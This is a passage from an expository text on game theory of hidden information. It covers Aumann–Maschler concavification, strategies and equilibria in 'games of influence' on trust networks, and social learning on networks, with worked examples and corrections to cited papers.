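Silence is also hard to interpret when the listener does not know what the speaker wants. Suppose half of all advisers earn a commission if the manager signs and the other half earn one if she does not, and each speaks only when his honest opinion helps him. If half of the contracts are safe, a silent adviser is equally likely to think the contract safe or unsafe, so the manager learns nothing from his silence. In the 2016 game, agents know each other's goals and are uncertain only about hidden opinions. The argument also depends on the ban on lying. Without it, a speaker who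 thinks p is false could say that it is true, and the problem would become one of cheap talk.

### One informed player: the theory of Aumann and Maschler

The disclosure argument covers a single decision to speak or stay silent. Over many rounds, anything a player does can give away what he knows, even if he never states it. The game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out the basic theory of this problem. *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side* dates their work to 1966–68. Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, introduces the theory with three small games.

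Each game has two players, and one player's gain is the other's loss. Before the first round, chance selects state A with probability x and state B otherwise, and the state never changes. Only the informed player learns which state was selected. In every round, he chooses top or bottom while the uninformed player chooses left or right. Both then see the two choices but not the payoff. The players care only about the average payoff in the long run.

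In one game, the informed player gets 1 if the choices are top and left in state A or bottom and right in state B, and 0 otherwise.

| | State A: left | State A: right | State B: left | State B: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the informed player always plays top in state A and bottom in state B, his long-run average is 0, because his first move reveals the state. If he plays top, his opponent knows that the state is A and plays right from then on. If he plays bottom, his opponent knows that it is B and plays left. Either way, the informed player earns nothing after the first round. If there were only one round, the same plan would be best, and at x = ½ it would earn ½ on average.

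Suppose instead that he ignores what he knows and plays the same way in both states. His average payoff for top and left is then x, and for bottom and right it is 1 − x. If he plays top with probability t, he earns tx when his opponent plays left and (1 − t)(1 − x) when his opponent plays right. His opponent will choose whichever is smaller, so he does best to make them equal, which he does by setting t = 1 − x. He then earns

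u(x) = x(1 − x)

in every round, whatever his opponent does. At x = ½ this is ¼. His opponent never learns anything, because his moves do not depend on the state. Renault shows that this is the most he can guarantee in the long run. He knows exactly which game he is playing, and his best plan is to behave as if he didn't.

With the signs reversed, the informed player loses 1 in state A if the choices are top and left, loses 1 in state B if they are bottom and right, and otherwise gets 0. If he plays bottom in state A and top in state B, he never loses anything. His opponent learns the state after one round but cannot exploit this. If the informed player ignored his information, the same calculation as before would give u(x) = −x(1 − x), an average loss of ¼ per round at x = ½, so he should use all his information from the start.

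### Concavification

Both answers come from one general method. Suppose the informed player's opponent thinks state A has probability x, and let u(x) be the payoff the informed player can guarantee if his moves never depend on the state. He can always get u(x), but he may do better by first revealing some information, which changes his opponent's belief, and then playing without revealing anything more.

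The speaker can move the probability the listener assigns to state A from x to any set of new values x₁, x₂ and so on, with probabilities λ₁, λ₂ and so on, as long as the average of the new values, weighted by those probabilities, is x. To do this, he chooses his first action at random, picking signal s with probability λₛxₛ/x in state A and λₛ(1 − xₛ)/(1 − x) in state B. The averaging condition follows from the laws of probability, and it means that a listener who knows the speaker's strategy and updates correctly may be misled on a particular occasion but not on average.

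The informed player can therefore guarantee the best weighted average of u that he can reach in this way:

cav u(x) = the maximum of Σₛ λₛu(xₛ), where Σₛ λₛxₛ = x

The curve cav u is the lowest one that lies on or above u and never bends upwards, like a string pulled tight over the graph of u. Constructing this curve is called *concavification*. Aumann and Maschler proved that the long-run value of the game is cav u(x).

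In the first game, u(x) = x(1 − x) is a hump, so the string lies along it and the informed player gains nothing by revealing information. For example, if he moved his opponent's belief from ½ to either ¼ or ¾, he would earn 3/16 instead of ¼. With the signs reversed, the curve hangs below its endpoints, which are both 0, and the string runs straight between them. The informed player reaches the string by revealing the state, which moves his opponent's belief to 0 or 1.

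In Renault's remaining example, the best plan lies in between. The uninformed player now chooses among three columns, and the informed player's payoffs are as follows.

| | State A: left | State A: middle | State A: right | State B: left | State B: middle | State B: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose the states are equally likely. If the informed player reveals the state, his opponent plays middle in state A and left in state B, and the informed player earns 0. If he reveals nothing, his opponent plays right, and the informed player's gains and losses cancel out, so he again earns 0.

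Suppose the informed player picks one row at the start and plays it in every round. He picks top with probability ¾ in state A and ¼ in state B. An opponent who sees top thinks that state A has probability ¾. Against top, left then gives the informed player an average of 3, while middle and right each give him 1. If he picks bottom, left and middle swap roles. He therefore earns at least 1 per round, whereas full secrecy and full disclosure both earn him nothing. His opponent learns enough to avoid whichever of left and middle would give him more, but too little to find a column that would give him nothing.

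The table compares the three games at x = ½.

| Game | Reveal nothing | Reveal everything | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains at top-left in A, bottom-right in B | ¼ | 0 | ¼, reveal nothing |
| Same game with signs reversed | −¼ | 0 | 0, reveal everything |
| Three columns | 0 | 0 | 1, reveal part |

The informed player can't do better by releasing his information slowly over thousands of rounds, because his opponent's belief is a probability and must stay between 0 and 1. Over T rounds, the expected size of the change in that belief averages at most √(x(1 − x)/T) per round. At x = ½ and over 10,000 rounds, that is at most 0.005. So in nearly all rounds he reveals almost nothing and earns at most about u of the current belief. Since the beliefs average out to x, his long-run average cannot exceed cav u(x). In a short game he can earn more, as he did in the single round that was worth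 ½.

Following these beliefs requires knowing the informed player's strategy, which a real opponent is unlikely to know. Renault also describes a defence that does not need this knowledge. The uninformed player chooses a large number T, plays an optimal strategy for a game of T rounds, then forgets everything and starts again. If T is large enough, this holds the informed player as close to cav u(x) as one likes.

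### From secret states to hidden opinions

Aumann and Maschler's theory doesn't apply directly to games of influence. Its secret is a fixed fact that one player knows, whereas in games of influence each agent may hide several opinions, and these can change in every round. Aumann and Maschler's players also start with a probability for each possible state, which the agents in the 2016 paper don't have.

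The difference between hiding an opinion and keeping it secret does carry over. If an adviser speaks only when he thinks the contract is safe, anyone who knows his strategy can tell his opinion whether he speaks or stays silent. To keep it secret from them, he would have to stay silent even when he thinks the contract is safe, and so give up the chance to persuade the manager honestly. As in Renault's games, whether that is worthwhile depends on what others could do with the information.

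Partial disclosure is harder in a game of influence because strategies there involve no chance. With a single issue, either an agent's behaviour depends on its opinion, and anyone who knows the strategy can learn that opinion, or the behaviour reveals nothing about it. With more issues, the agent can use another hidden opinion in place of chance. For example, an adviser might stay silent about the contract whenever he thinks that q is false, and otherwise speak only if he thinks the contract is safe. An observer who does not know his opinion on q then learns something from his silence, but cannot tell whether he thinks the contract is safe.

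Later work has relaxed two of Aumann and Maschler's assumptions that do not fit games of influence well. One is that the players' interests are exactly opposed, which is rarely true of colleagues. *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side* drops this assumption for games between two players, one of whom has private information. If the players are patient, any equilibrium's payoffs can be approximated by those of an equilibrium in which the informed player reveals information only a finite number of times.

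The other assumption is that players care about their average payoff. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) study opposed players whose payoff can be any function of the long run that stays the same when a finite number of rounds change. Goals of the form *eventually always*, such as lasting consensus, have this property. The informed player can still guarantee the concavified value and no more, but his opponent may be unable to limit him to it. In one of their examples, the most he can guarantee is less than the lowest limit his opponent can impose, so the game has no value.

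## What an agent can guarantee from its place in the network

Aumann and Maschler's informed player can guarantee a certain average payoff whatever his opponent does. In a game of influence, a goal is either attained or not, so the corresponding guarantee is a *winning strategy*, one that attains the agent's goal whatever strategies the others follow, even strategies that go against their own interests. To check whether an agent has a winning strategy, one can therefore ignore the other agents' goals and look only at the network, the update rule and the initial state.

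In the contract example, the adviser has no winning strategy for getting the manager to sign, because the accountant can always decline to speak in favour of the contract.

A *weakly dominant strategy* need not always succeed, but it must succeed whenever another of the agent's strategies would have succeeded against the same behaviour by the others. An agent therefore never has reason to regret following one. Every winning strategy is weakly dominant. If the goal is unreachable whatever everybody does, all of the agent's strategies are trivially weakly dominant, because none can succeed.

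### Ann, Bob and Jesse

Grandi and colleagues (2017) illustrate both ideas with three agents who have the same names as the residents in the swimming-pool example. Ann thinks p is true, while Bob and Jesse think it is false. Ann trusts nobody, Bob trusts Ann, and Jesse trusts both Ann and Bob. Ann wants Jesse to think p is true from some round on.

Ann wins by speaking in every round. Bob hears only her, so he switches in the first round. If he is silent in that round, Jesse hears only Ann and switches too. If he speaks, Jesse hears one opinion on each side and keeps her own. From the second round on, Bob agrees with Ann, so Jesse hears only that p is true. She therefore switches by the second round at the latest and has no reason to switch back.

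The plan doesn't depend on what Bob and Jesse think at the start. It is also uniform, since Ann does the same thing in every state. So even in the 2016 game, where she may not see their opinions, she knows that she will succeed.

If the link from Ann to Jesse is removed, Ann can reach Jesse only through Bob. She can still change Bob's mind, but she can't make him pass the opinion on. If he hides it in every round, Jesse hears nothing and goes on thinking p is false. Bob can block Ann even after he agrees with her.

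The 2016 paper wrongly says here that Bob can stop Ann by revealing his opinion. If Ann speaks throughout, revealing it helps her. In the first round Bob shows that he thinks p is false, which Jesse already thinks, and in the second he shows his new opinion, which Jesse then adopts. The 2017 version corrects this by having Bob hide his opinion instead.

Both versions also state that always speaking is still weakly dominant for Ann. This is true if Bob decides in advance which rounds he will speak in. By speaking at once, Ann converts him as early as possible, so she can fail only if he is silent from the second round on, and then no other strategy would have worked either.

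However, a strategy can depend on whether Ann's opinion is visible, since that is part of the state. Suppose Bob hides his opinion in any round that begins with Ann's visible, and shows it in any round that begins with hers hidden. If Ann always shows her opinion, Bob hides his from the second round at the latest, and Jesse never changes her mind. If Ann alternates between showing and hiding her opinion, Bob adopts it in a round when she shows it, and later shows it himself in a round that begins with hers hidden. Jesse then changes her mind permanently. Always showing her opinion is therefore not weakly dominant for Ann, because alternating does better against this strategy of Bob's.

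If Bob can remember the whole history, no strategy of Ann's is weakly dominant. Any strategy she follows has her either speak or hide in the first round. Bob can stay silent for ever if she makes that opening move, and speak in every later round if she makes the opposite one. Her strategy then fails, while starting with the opposite move and speaking from then on succeeds.

The same example casts doubt on a more general claim in the 2016 paper. Grandi and colleagues consider networks without cycles in which each source, meaning an agent who trusts nobody, influences exactly one other agent. They state that every source has a weakly dominant strategy as long as the sources' goals can all be achieved together. Ann is such a source once she has lost her link to Jesse. In the proof sketch, they treat all of a source's strategies as equivalent when its goal concerns agents it does not influence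 directly, but Ann can still influence Jesse through Bob.

### Exclusive control

Some goals are about what certain agents will think, such as "eventually j thinks p is true". According to the 2016 paper by Grandi and colleagues, agent i has a winning strategy for such a goal for all initial states if and only if i *controls* every agent the goal mentions. In the simplest case, i controls j by being j's only influencer.

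Control is necessary because, if j also listens to some k outside i's control, there is an initial state in which j and k both think p is false. Agent k can then prevent j from ever hearing unanimous disagreement just by stating its opinion. Grandi and colleagues conclude that winning strategies are too demanding for games of influence, because they exist only where one agent controls another.

But even exclusive control does not guarantee that an agent can reach its goal from every initial state. Suppose i is j's only influencer, i trusts nobody, and i wants j to think p is true from some round on.

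| i's opinion on p | j's opinion on p | What attains i's goal |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | anything |
| true | false | speaking |
| false | true | staying silent for ever |
| false | false | nothing |

In the last row, i can speak, which confirms j's opinion, or hide, which leaves it unchanged. To change j's opinion, i would have to say that p is true, which the game doesn't allow because i would be lying. In the 2016 paper's proof, i hides whenever its opinion conflicts with its goal. This works in the third row, where j already has the opinion i wants, but not in the last. An agent with exclusive control can spread an opinion it holds, but it can only preserve an opinion it doesn't hold, not create it.

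The definition of control also needs correcting. For longer paths, it requires i to control every agent on the path, so Ann would control Jesse even when she can reach Jesse only through Bob. The example with Bob's silence contradicts this.

A definition that fits both versions of the example builds a list of agents, starting with those whose only influencer is i. It then repeatedly adds anyone who trusts i directly and whose other influencers are all on the list already, until there is nobody left to add. Bob is on Ann's list in both networks, but Jesse is on it only when she trusts Ann directly.

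If i trusts nobody and thinks p is true, it can persuade everyone on the list by always speaking. The agents who trust only i adopt its opinion in the first round. Those added to the list next then hear i, and perhaps some of the first group, all saying that p is true, so they adopt that opinion too. The same happens with each later group on the list.

Agent i has no such guarantee for anyone else. Suppose every agent off the list starts out thinking p is false and always speaks, while everyone on the list stays silent. An agent off the list who trusts another agent off the list hears at least one opinion against p, so it keeps its own. An agent off the list who trusts no other agent off the list cannot trust i either, or it would be on the list, so it hears nobody and also keeps its opinion.

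A deadline makes a goal harder to guarantee. Even with her direct link, Ann cannot guarantee that Jesse will think p is true in the *next* state, because Bob can object in the first round. To guarantee a goal with a one-round deadline, she would need to be Jesse's only influencer.

An agent cannot guarantee goals about what other agents show. Grandi and colleagues point out that an agent who wants another to make its opinion visible has no winning strategy, since the other can always hide it. For the same reason, the adviser can make sure that the accountant learns his opinion, but cannot make sure of learning the accountant's.

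### Lasting agreement with one's followers

An agent who can't lie is better placed if it wants agreement and doesn't mind which opinion the group agrees on. In 2017, Grandi and colleagues studied networks without cycles in which every agent has at most one influencer. They proved that an agent on such a network can guarantee lasting consensus on p with its followers, the agents who trust it directly, by always revealing its opinion.

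In these networks, each agent has a single chain of influencers leading back to a source. The proof relies on the fact that an agent d steps from its source changes its opinion on p at most d times.

- A source has no influencers, so it never changes its opinion. This is the case d = 0.
- An agent further down can change only by adopting its influencer's current opinion. Between two successive changes, say from 0 to 1 and back to 0, the influencer must itself have gone from 1 to 0. The agent can therefore change at most once more often than its influencer does.
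- Each step away from the source adds at most one change, which gives the bound of d.

Agent a therefore changes its mind only finitely many times, whatever the others do. In the round after its last change, it speaks, and all its followers adopt its opinion because they have no other influencer. They hear the same opinion from then on, so the agreement lasts.

The bound is exact. If four agents in a row start with opinions 0, 1, 0, 1 and always speak, their opinions become 0, 0, 1, 0, then 0, 0, 0, 1, and finally 0, 0, 0, 0. The last agent, three steps from the source, changes opinion three times.

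Both conditions on the network are needed. The two agents who keep swapping opinions form a cycle and never agree. If a follower has another influencer who never changes its mind and always speaks, the follower may hear both opinions in every round and never adopt a's.

The result sets no limit on how long agreement takes, although the number of changes is limited. An influencer further up the chain can stay silent for a thousand rounds and then speak, which may upset an agreement that looked settled. The agent also cannot choose what the agreement will be. If the manager trusts only the adviser, and the adviser trusts only a senior partner, the adviser can guarantee that he and the manager will end up agreeing about the contract, but the partner may decide whether they agree that it is safe or unsafe.

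An agent can follow the strategy of always revealing its opinion without knowing any hidden opinions, so this guarantee also holds in the 2016 game. With several issues, the guarantee holds for each issue separately, but not for the stricter formula that combines them.

Grandi and colleagues see the result as a sign that winning strategies can achieve little. The guarantee covers only direct followers. An agent two steps away may never hear anything, just as Jesse heard nothing when Bob hid his opinion.

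### When speaking defeats its own purpose

Lasting influence over direct followers is even easier to guarantee than consensus. If a follower trusts only agent a, and a always speaks, the follower's next opinion is a's current one. This works on any network, including one with cycles.

Speaking can hinder an agent who wants to influence someone farther away in the network. Grandi and colleagues show this with a counterexample to the intuition that an agent who wants influence should always reveal its opinion, since under the unanimity rule doing so can only help the opinion spread. In the row of four agents, agent 2 wants lasting influence over agent 4. Agent 1 always speaks, and agent 3 speaks unless the first three agree.

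| State | Opinions if agent 2 always speaks | Opinions if agent 2 hides in round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| After round 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| After round 2 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| From then on | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

If agent 2 speaks in the first round, it passes its opinion, 1, to agent 3, but in the same round it hears agent 1 and switches to 0. In the second round, agent 3 passes the 1 to agent 4 and adopts agent 2's new opinion, 0. Agent 3 then falls silent, leaving agent 4 with the opinion that agent 2 abandoned in the first round. If agent 2 instead hides its opinion at the start, it never passes the 1 to agent 3.

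Agent 2 can't correct the mistake by hiding its opinion later. As long as agent 3 thinks p is true, it disagrees with the first two agents, so it speaks and gives agent 4 the opinion 1. In the round when agent 3 adopts agent 2's opinion, 0, it still shows its old opinion, and after that it is silent. Against these strategies, then, agent 2 attains its goal if and only if it hides its opinion in the first round.

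Always speaking is therefore not weakly dominant, even for an agent whose only goal is influence, a point Grandi and colleagues highlight in the slides for their 2017 talk. Ann's problem arose because Bob reacted to her. Agent 2's problem doesn't depend on anyone reacting, since the result would be the same if agent 3 had decided in advance to speak in the first two rounds and then stop. Agent 2 is about to change its mind, which Ann never does, so by speaking it spreads an opinion that it will no longer hold when agent 4 receives it.

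Hiding first can also fail. Suppose that all four opinions are visible at the start, agent 1 now always stays silent, and agent 3 speaks until it sees that agent 2 has hidden its opinion, then falls silent for good. Agent 2 hears nobody and keeps believing p is true. If it always speaks, agent 3 adopts that opinion in the first round and passes it to agent 4 in the second, so agent 2 has lasting influence. If it hides in the first round, agent 3 passes its own opinion, 0, to agent 4 and never speaks again, so agent 4 stays at 0 while agent 2 stays at 1. Agent 2 must either speak or hide in the first round, and each choice fails in a case where the other would have succeeded, so it has no weakly dominant strategy.

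## Which equilibria exist

An agent with no winning or weakly dominant strategy can still choose well if it knows how the others will play. In a Nash equilibrium, each agent's strategy is a *best response* to the others' strategies. Grandi and colleagues define a best response differently in the two versions of the game, and they prove existence for only a few combinations of network and goals.

### Best responses under uncertainty

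In the 2017 game, a best response is a strategy that attains the agent's goal, or any strategy at all if none would attain it. The 2016 game is harder, because an agent can know another's strategy and still be unable to predict its actions, which may depend on opinions it hides. Grandi and colleagues therefore compare worst cases. Agent i's strategy Qᵢ is a best response to the others' strategies Q₋ᵢ if, for every alternative Q′ᵢ,

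min Uᵢ(S, Qᵢ, Q₋ᵢ) ≥ min Uᵢ(S, Q′ᵢ, Q₋ᵢ)

Both minimums are over the initial states S that i cannot distinguish from the real one, and Uᵢ is 1 if i attains its goal and 0 if it doesn't. Because Uᵢ has only two values, Qᵢ is a best response if it succeeds in every state i considers possible, or if i has no strategy that does.

The adviser in the earlier example wants the manager to end up agreeing with the accountant, whose opinion is hidden. Speaking works only if the accountant thinks the contract is safe, and staying silent works only if he doesn't. Both choices therefore have a worst case of 0, so both are best responses.

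Suppose the adviser is 90% sure that the accountant thinks the contract is safe. In a *Bayesian game*, a framework John Harsanyi introduced in the 1960s, players assign such probabilities and maximise their expected payoff. Speaking succeeds with probability 0.9 and silence with probability 0.1, so only speaking is a best response. Under the worst-case rule, the two would be equally good even if the adviser were 99.9% sure.

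The Bayesian answer depends heavily on the probabilities, though, and flips when the adviser's 90% drops below 50%. *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* (2020) mentions this sensitivity as a reason to look for notions of equilibrium that need no probabilities. One is *ex-post equilibrium*, which requires each player's strategy to be a best response in every possible state. The adviser cannot meet this requirement, because no single strategy of his is best in both states. *Distributionally Robust Game Theory* (2015) describes a less demanding alternative called robust games, where each player maximises its worst-case expected payoff.

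The 2016 definition belongs to the same family as robust games, but it is much coarser because goals are all-or-nothing. An agent who cannot be sure of success is indifferent between all its strategies, including those it has every reason to think will fail. This makes equilibria easier to find but less informative about what a sensible agent would do.

### Agreement on a fully connected network

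The 2016 paper's main existence result is about a group in which everyone trusts everyone else and each agent wants all the others to believe p at some point after the start. In the equilibrium, the agents who believe p always reveal their opinion and the rest hide theirs.

Suppose at least one agent believes p. In the first round:

- Each believer hears only other believers, or nobody, and keeps its opinion.
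- Each non-believer hears at least one believer and no opposing opinion, so it switches.

Everyone now thinks p is true, and nobody will change their mind again. All the agents have attained their goals, so none can gain by deviating.

The 2016 game has one more case to check. A non-believer who sees no believer cannot rule out that nobody believes p. No strategy would work if nobody believes p, so the non-believer's worst case is failure whatever it does, and following the plan is still a best response.

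The non-believers here think p is false but want the others to believe it. With one believer and 99 non-believers, all 100 agents believe p after one round, although nobody has lied.

Grandi and colleagues state the theorem for any initial state, but it requires at least one agent who believes p at the start. If everybody initially thinks p is false, nobody ever changes their mind. The plan is then still an equilibrium, but everybody fails to reach their goal.

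The network condition is stronger than necessary. Grandi and colleagues point out that the result fails if an agent is isolated, because nobody can change its opinion. But the same plan works, though it takes more rounds, on any network where each agent can reach every other through a chain of trust. Believers never hear an opposing opinion, so they never switch, and in each round p spreads to everyone who trusts a believer.

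The paper also claims that each agent's part of the plan is weakly dominant. This is false because the other agents may react to whose opinion is visible, which is also why always speaking was not weakly dominant for Ann. Suppose that a and b think p is true, c and d think it is false, and all four opinions are visible. Suppose also that b, c and d speak in any round that begins with a's opinion visible and hide in any round that begins with it hidden. If a follows the plan, everybody speaks in every round, each agent hears both opinions, and nobody ever switches.

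If a hides in the first round instead, b hears only c and d, and switches to thinking p is false. Agent a still hears both sides and keeps its opinion. The other three then fall silent, so when a speaks in the second round, they hear only a and all adopt its opinion. The plan is still an equilibrium, because in equilibrium the others follow it too and don't react this way.

It is also not the only equilibrium. Suppose three agents all trust one another, only a believes p, and everyone always speaks. Agent a hears two opposing opinions and switches. Agents b and c each hear both sides and keep their opinions. After one round nobody believes p, so all three have permanently failed to achieve their goals.

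None of them could have prevented this alone. If a hides, it still hears b and c and switches. If b hides, c hears only a and adopts a's opinion, but a adopts c's in the same round. From then on a and c swap opinions every round, so they never believe p at the same time, and b never switches because it always hears both opinions. If b speaks again later, the last agent who believes p stops believing it. The same argument applies to c, so this is also an equilibrium.

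The adviser, the accountant and the lawyer also had a good and a bad equilibrium, but here the bad one makes success permanently impossible after one round. The results on games of influence don't address how to decide between equilibria, a problem game theorists call *equilibrium selection*. The agents in the model can't discuss who should keep quiet, as real colleagues with a shared goal could, because they can only show or hide their opinions on the issues.

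### Two agents who trust each other

In 2017, Grandi and colleagues looked at two agents who trust only each other and want lasting consensus, but don't mind which opinion they share. If they disagree about p at the start, one round has these results:

| | Agent 2 speaks | Agent 2 hides |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 speaks | they swap opinions and still disagree | both have agent 1's opinion |
| Agent 1 hides | both have agent 2's opinion | both keep their opinions and still disagree |

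The two players agree as soon as exactly one of them speaks, and after that neither changes its mind. Grandi and colleagues liken this to anti-coordination games, in which players do best by making different choices.

*Games of influence* proves that an equilibrium exists by taking any strategy for agent 1 and having agent 2 do the opposite in every state where the two disagree. The same idea shows that every equilibrium of the complete-information game leads to consensus, because if the two agents disagreed forever, either could gain by doing the opposite of what the other does in the first round.

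There are still at least two equilibria. In one, agent 1 always speaks and agent 2 always hides, so agent 1's opinion prevails. In the other, they swap roles and agent 2's opinion prevails. Neither depends on hidden opinions, so both are also equilibria of the 2016 game. Two stubborn people would each prefer the other to give way, but that preference cannot be represented in the consensus goal.

### When one agent wants agreement and the other does not

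The equilibrium disappears if the two agents have opposite goals. Suppose they disagree at the start. Agent 1 wants them to agree at some point, and agent 2 wants them to disagree forever. Agreement can't be undone, so agent 1 needs their actions to differ in at least one round, while agent 2 needs their actions to match in every round.

Under complete information, no pair of deterministic strategies is an equilibrium:

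- If the strategies lead to agreement, agent 2 can switch to copying the action that agent 1's strategy prescribes in each round. They then disagree for ever, so agent 2 gains.
- If the strategies lead to permanent disagreement, agent 1 can do the opposite of agent 2 in the first round. They then agree, so agent 1 gains.

This is the structure of matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails, one wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. The losing player can always do better by changing its choice.

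The 2016 game also has no equilibrium here if both opinions are visible at the start. But if agent 1's opinion is hidden, agent 2 cannot rule out that they already agree, in which case agent 2 fails whatever it does. Under the worst-case rule, all of agent 2's strategies therefore count as failures, which makes each of them a best response. This creates an equilibrium in which agent 2 always speaks and agent 1 always hides, even though agent 2 could have kept the disagreement going by hiding too.

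Agent 1 can do much better by tossing a fair coin in each round to decide whether to speak. Agent 2 has to act without seeing the result, so whatever it does, the two actions differ with probability ½. The probability that they still disagree after t rounds is (½)ᵗ, which is less than one in a thousand after ten rounds. On average, agreement takes two rounds.

Agent 1 therefore succeeds with probability 1. Computer scientists call this *almost-sure* winning rather than *sure* winning, because the actions could keep matching forever, but the probability of this is zero. *With a little help from your friends* (2023) illustrates the same effect with a repeated penny-matching game. Once agents may randomize, the game has an equilibrium in which agent 1 tosses its coin and agent 2 plays any strategy.

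This result depends on repetition. *Dicey Games* (2026) notes that in matching pennies played once, the highest probability of winning a player can guarantee is ½. If agent 1 had to bring about agreement within k rounds, the highest probability it could guarantee would be 1 − (½)ᵏ, because agent 2 could toss a coin too.

### Why there is no general existence theorem

John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions, played once, has an equilibrium if players may randomise. Games of influence do not always have one. The opposed-goals example has no equilibrium in deterministic strategies, and with a different goal there is none even when agents can randomise.

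Suppose that agents 1 and 2 both start out silent. Agent 1 wants one of them to break the silence alone, and agent 2 wants to prevent this. Agent 1's goal is an ordinary LTL formula:

(neither opinion is visible) *until* (exactly one opinion is visible)

The goal is only about visibility, so the trust network makes no difference. Agent 2 wins if nobody ever speaks or if both agents speak for the first time in the same round.

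If agent 1 speaks with probability 1% in each round, it succeeds with probability at least 99%. Agent 2 has only one chance to speak at the same time as agent 1, because agent 1 wins if agent 2 speaks alone. Lowering the 1% to 0.1% raises the guarantee to 99.9%. But agent 1 can't lower it to zero, because agent 2 would then win by staying silent too. Every strategy of agent 1's can be beaten with some positive probability, but agent 1 can make that probability as small as it likes.

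So no pair of strategies is an equilibrium. If agent 1's chance of success is below 100%, agent 1 can raise it by speaking with a smaller probability. If the chance is 100%, agent 2 can gain by speaking in the first round in which agent 1 might speak, or by staying silent for ever if agent 1 never would speak.

*Optimal strategies in concurrent reachability games* (2021) describes a general pattern in games where two players move simultaneously and one tries to reach a target. The player avoiding the target always has an optimal strategy, but the player trying to reach it may only be able to get arbitrarily close to the best probability of success. The paper also gives a procedure for finding the states from which that player has an optimal strategy.

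Any existence theorem for games of influence must therefore restrict the networks or the goals. *Games of Influence* restricts the networks to simple ones, such as certain kinds without cycles. The 2017 paper instead examines how hard it is to compute whether a particular game has an equilibrium.

### Agents who want the truth

Agent 1 can keep postponing its move in the last example because delay does not reduce its payoff. *Strategic Learning and the Topology of Social Networks* (Mossel, Sly and Tamuz, 2012) proves that an equilibrium always exists in a game where later payoffs count for less. With a discount factor λ between 0 and 1, an agent who changes its behaviour only from round T onwards can change its payoff by at most λᵀ. Postponing a move for a very long time therefore gives almost the same payoff as never making it, so the problem in the last example does not arise.

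Unlike games of influence, their game has a true answer, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each agent starts with one private signal about it, such as a piece of evidence that is right more often than not. In every round, each agent chooses 0 or 1 after seeing what its neighbours chose in earlier rounds. It earns 1 for each correct choice, but does not find out which choices were correct. Mossel and colleagues give the example of parents who decide each night whether to lay their baby on its back or its stomach. They can watch what other parents do, but get no direct feedback on how the position affects the baby's health.

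An agent's payoff depends only on its own choices and the truth, so no agent wants to mislead the others. But agents look ahead, so one may choose what it thinks is the wrong answer now if that leads others to reveal more later.

The agents learn the truth if the network is connected and *egalitarian*, which means that for some fixed numbers d and L:

- No agent observes more than d others.
- If i observes j, there is a chain of at most L observations leading from j back to i.

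On an infinite network of this kind, all agents eventually settle on the correct choice with probability 1. On a finite one, the probability of this approaches 1 as the number of agents grows. The signals can be weak, as long as they never leave an agent exactly undecided. The theorem holds in *every* equilibrium, so there is no need to determine which one the agents play, whereas the consensus theorem for games of influence establishes only that a good equilibrium exists.

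A simplified version of the proof uses an infinite square grid, in which each agent observes its four neighbours, and an equilibrium in which all agents use the same strategy. It builds on an earlier result that agents in games like this end up agreeing, whether or not they are right. By some late round T, any given agent has almost certainly settled on the common answer. If two agents are more than 2T steps apart, no information from the same source can have reached both of them, so their choices in round T are independent given the truth, even though they are almost certainly the same.

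Two independent choices can match almost every time only if each is almost certain in advance, so the truth practically determines what the agents choose. Their choices are also right more often than not, because each agent can do at least as well as by following its own signal. The agents must therefore choose correctly almost every time.

The second condition fails on a network called the royal family. A fixed number of royals observe one another, and every member of the public observes all the royals and their own next-door neighbours. Only one royal observes a member of the public. In one equilibrium, people ignore their own signals after seeing the royals' first choices, which are much stronger evidence. If the signals mislead every royal, everyone is wrong forever. The probability of this is small, but it does not shrink as the public grows.

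Mossel and colleagues present their theorem as a benchmark rather than a prediction, because their agents know the whole network and draw very complicated inferences from it. The theorem also gives no indication of how long learning takes. *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks* (Huang, Strack and Tamuz, 2021) studies the speed of learning when agents receive a new signal in every round. These agents all learn the truth eventually, but their speed has a limit that does not depend on the size or shape of the network. If each signal is right 90% of the time, no group learns more than ten times as fast as one agent alone, so a group of 1,000 loses at least 99% of its information. The limit exists because, if the agents' choices became very reliable evidence, everyone would follow those choices and ignore their own signals, and the choices would stop conveying anything new.

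*The Social Learning Barrier* (Brandl, 2025) shows that a similar limit applies to the slowest learner whatever strategies the agents follow, even if a planner designs them, so selfishness alone does not explain the limit. The choice most likely to be right is often not the one that would best show others what the agent has seen.

### Threats that nobody would carry out

Strategic behaviour does cause the failure in the other counterexample from Mossel and colleagues, the mad king. Observation is mutual in this network, so the second condition holds, but the king observes arbitrarily many people, which violates the first. He observes the people, a small court and a regent, who also observes a much larger bureaucracy. The people observe only the king.

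In the equilibrium that Mossel and colleagues construct, all the people choose 0 in the first two rounds, whatever their signals. If anyone chooses 1, the king will choose 1 forever, and the people will learn nothing from him. If they all choose 0, his choices reveal what the court knows and then, through the regent, what the bureaucracy knows. Each person gains more from this information than from following their own signal for two rounds. From then on they copy the king, so nobody ever learns what the people's signals were. The probability that the group gets the answer wrong therefore does not fall towards zero as the number of people grows.

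Impatient agents, who care only about the current round, would do better on this network. They would follow their own signals at the start, and the king would learn from them.

The equilibrium depends on a threat that would hurt the king himself, because choosing 1 forever means ignoring everything he learns. Mossel and colleagues suspect that he would have no incentive to carry it out, but they could neither prove nor disprove this. A Nash equilibrium requires only that nobody gains by deviating from what will actually happen, so it allows any threat that nobody expects to test.

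Games of influence have the same weakness. Suppose the manager trusts only the adviser. The adviser thinks the contract is safe, the manager thinks it is unsafe, and both start out silent. The adviser gets his commission if the manager thinks the contract is safe after exactly two rounds. The manager wants to keep her opinion hidden until he has shown his. His strategy is to speak only in rounds that begin with her opinion visible, and hers is to speak from the start.

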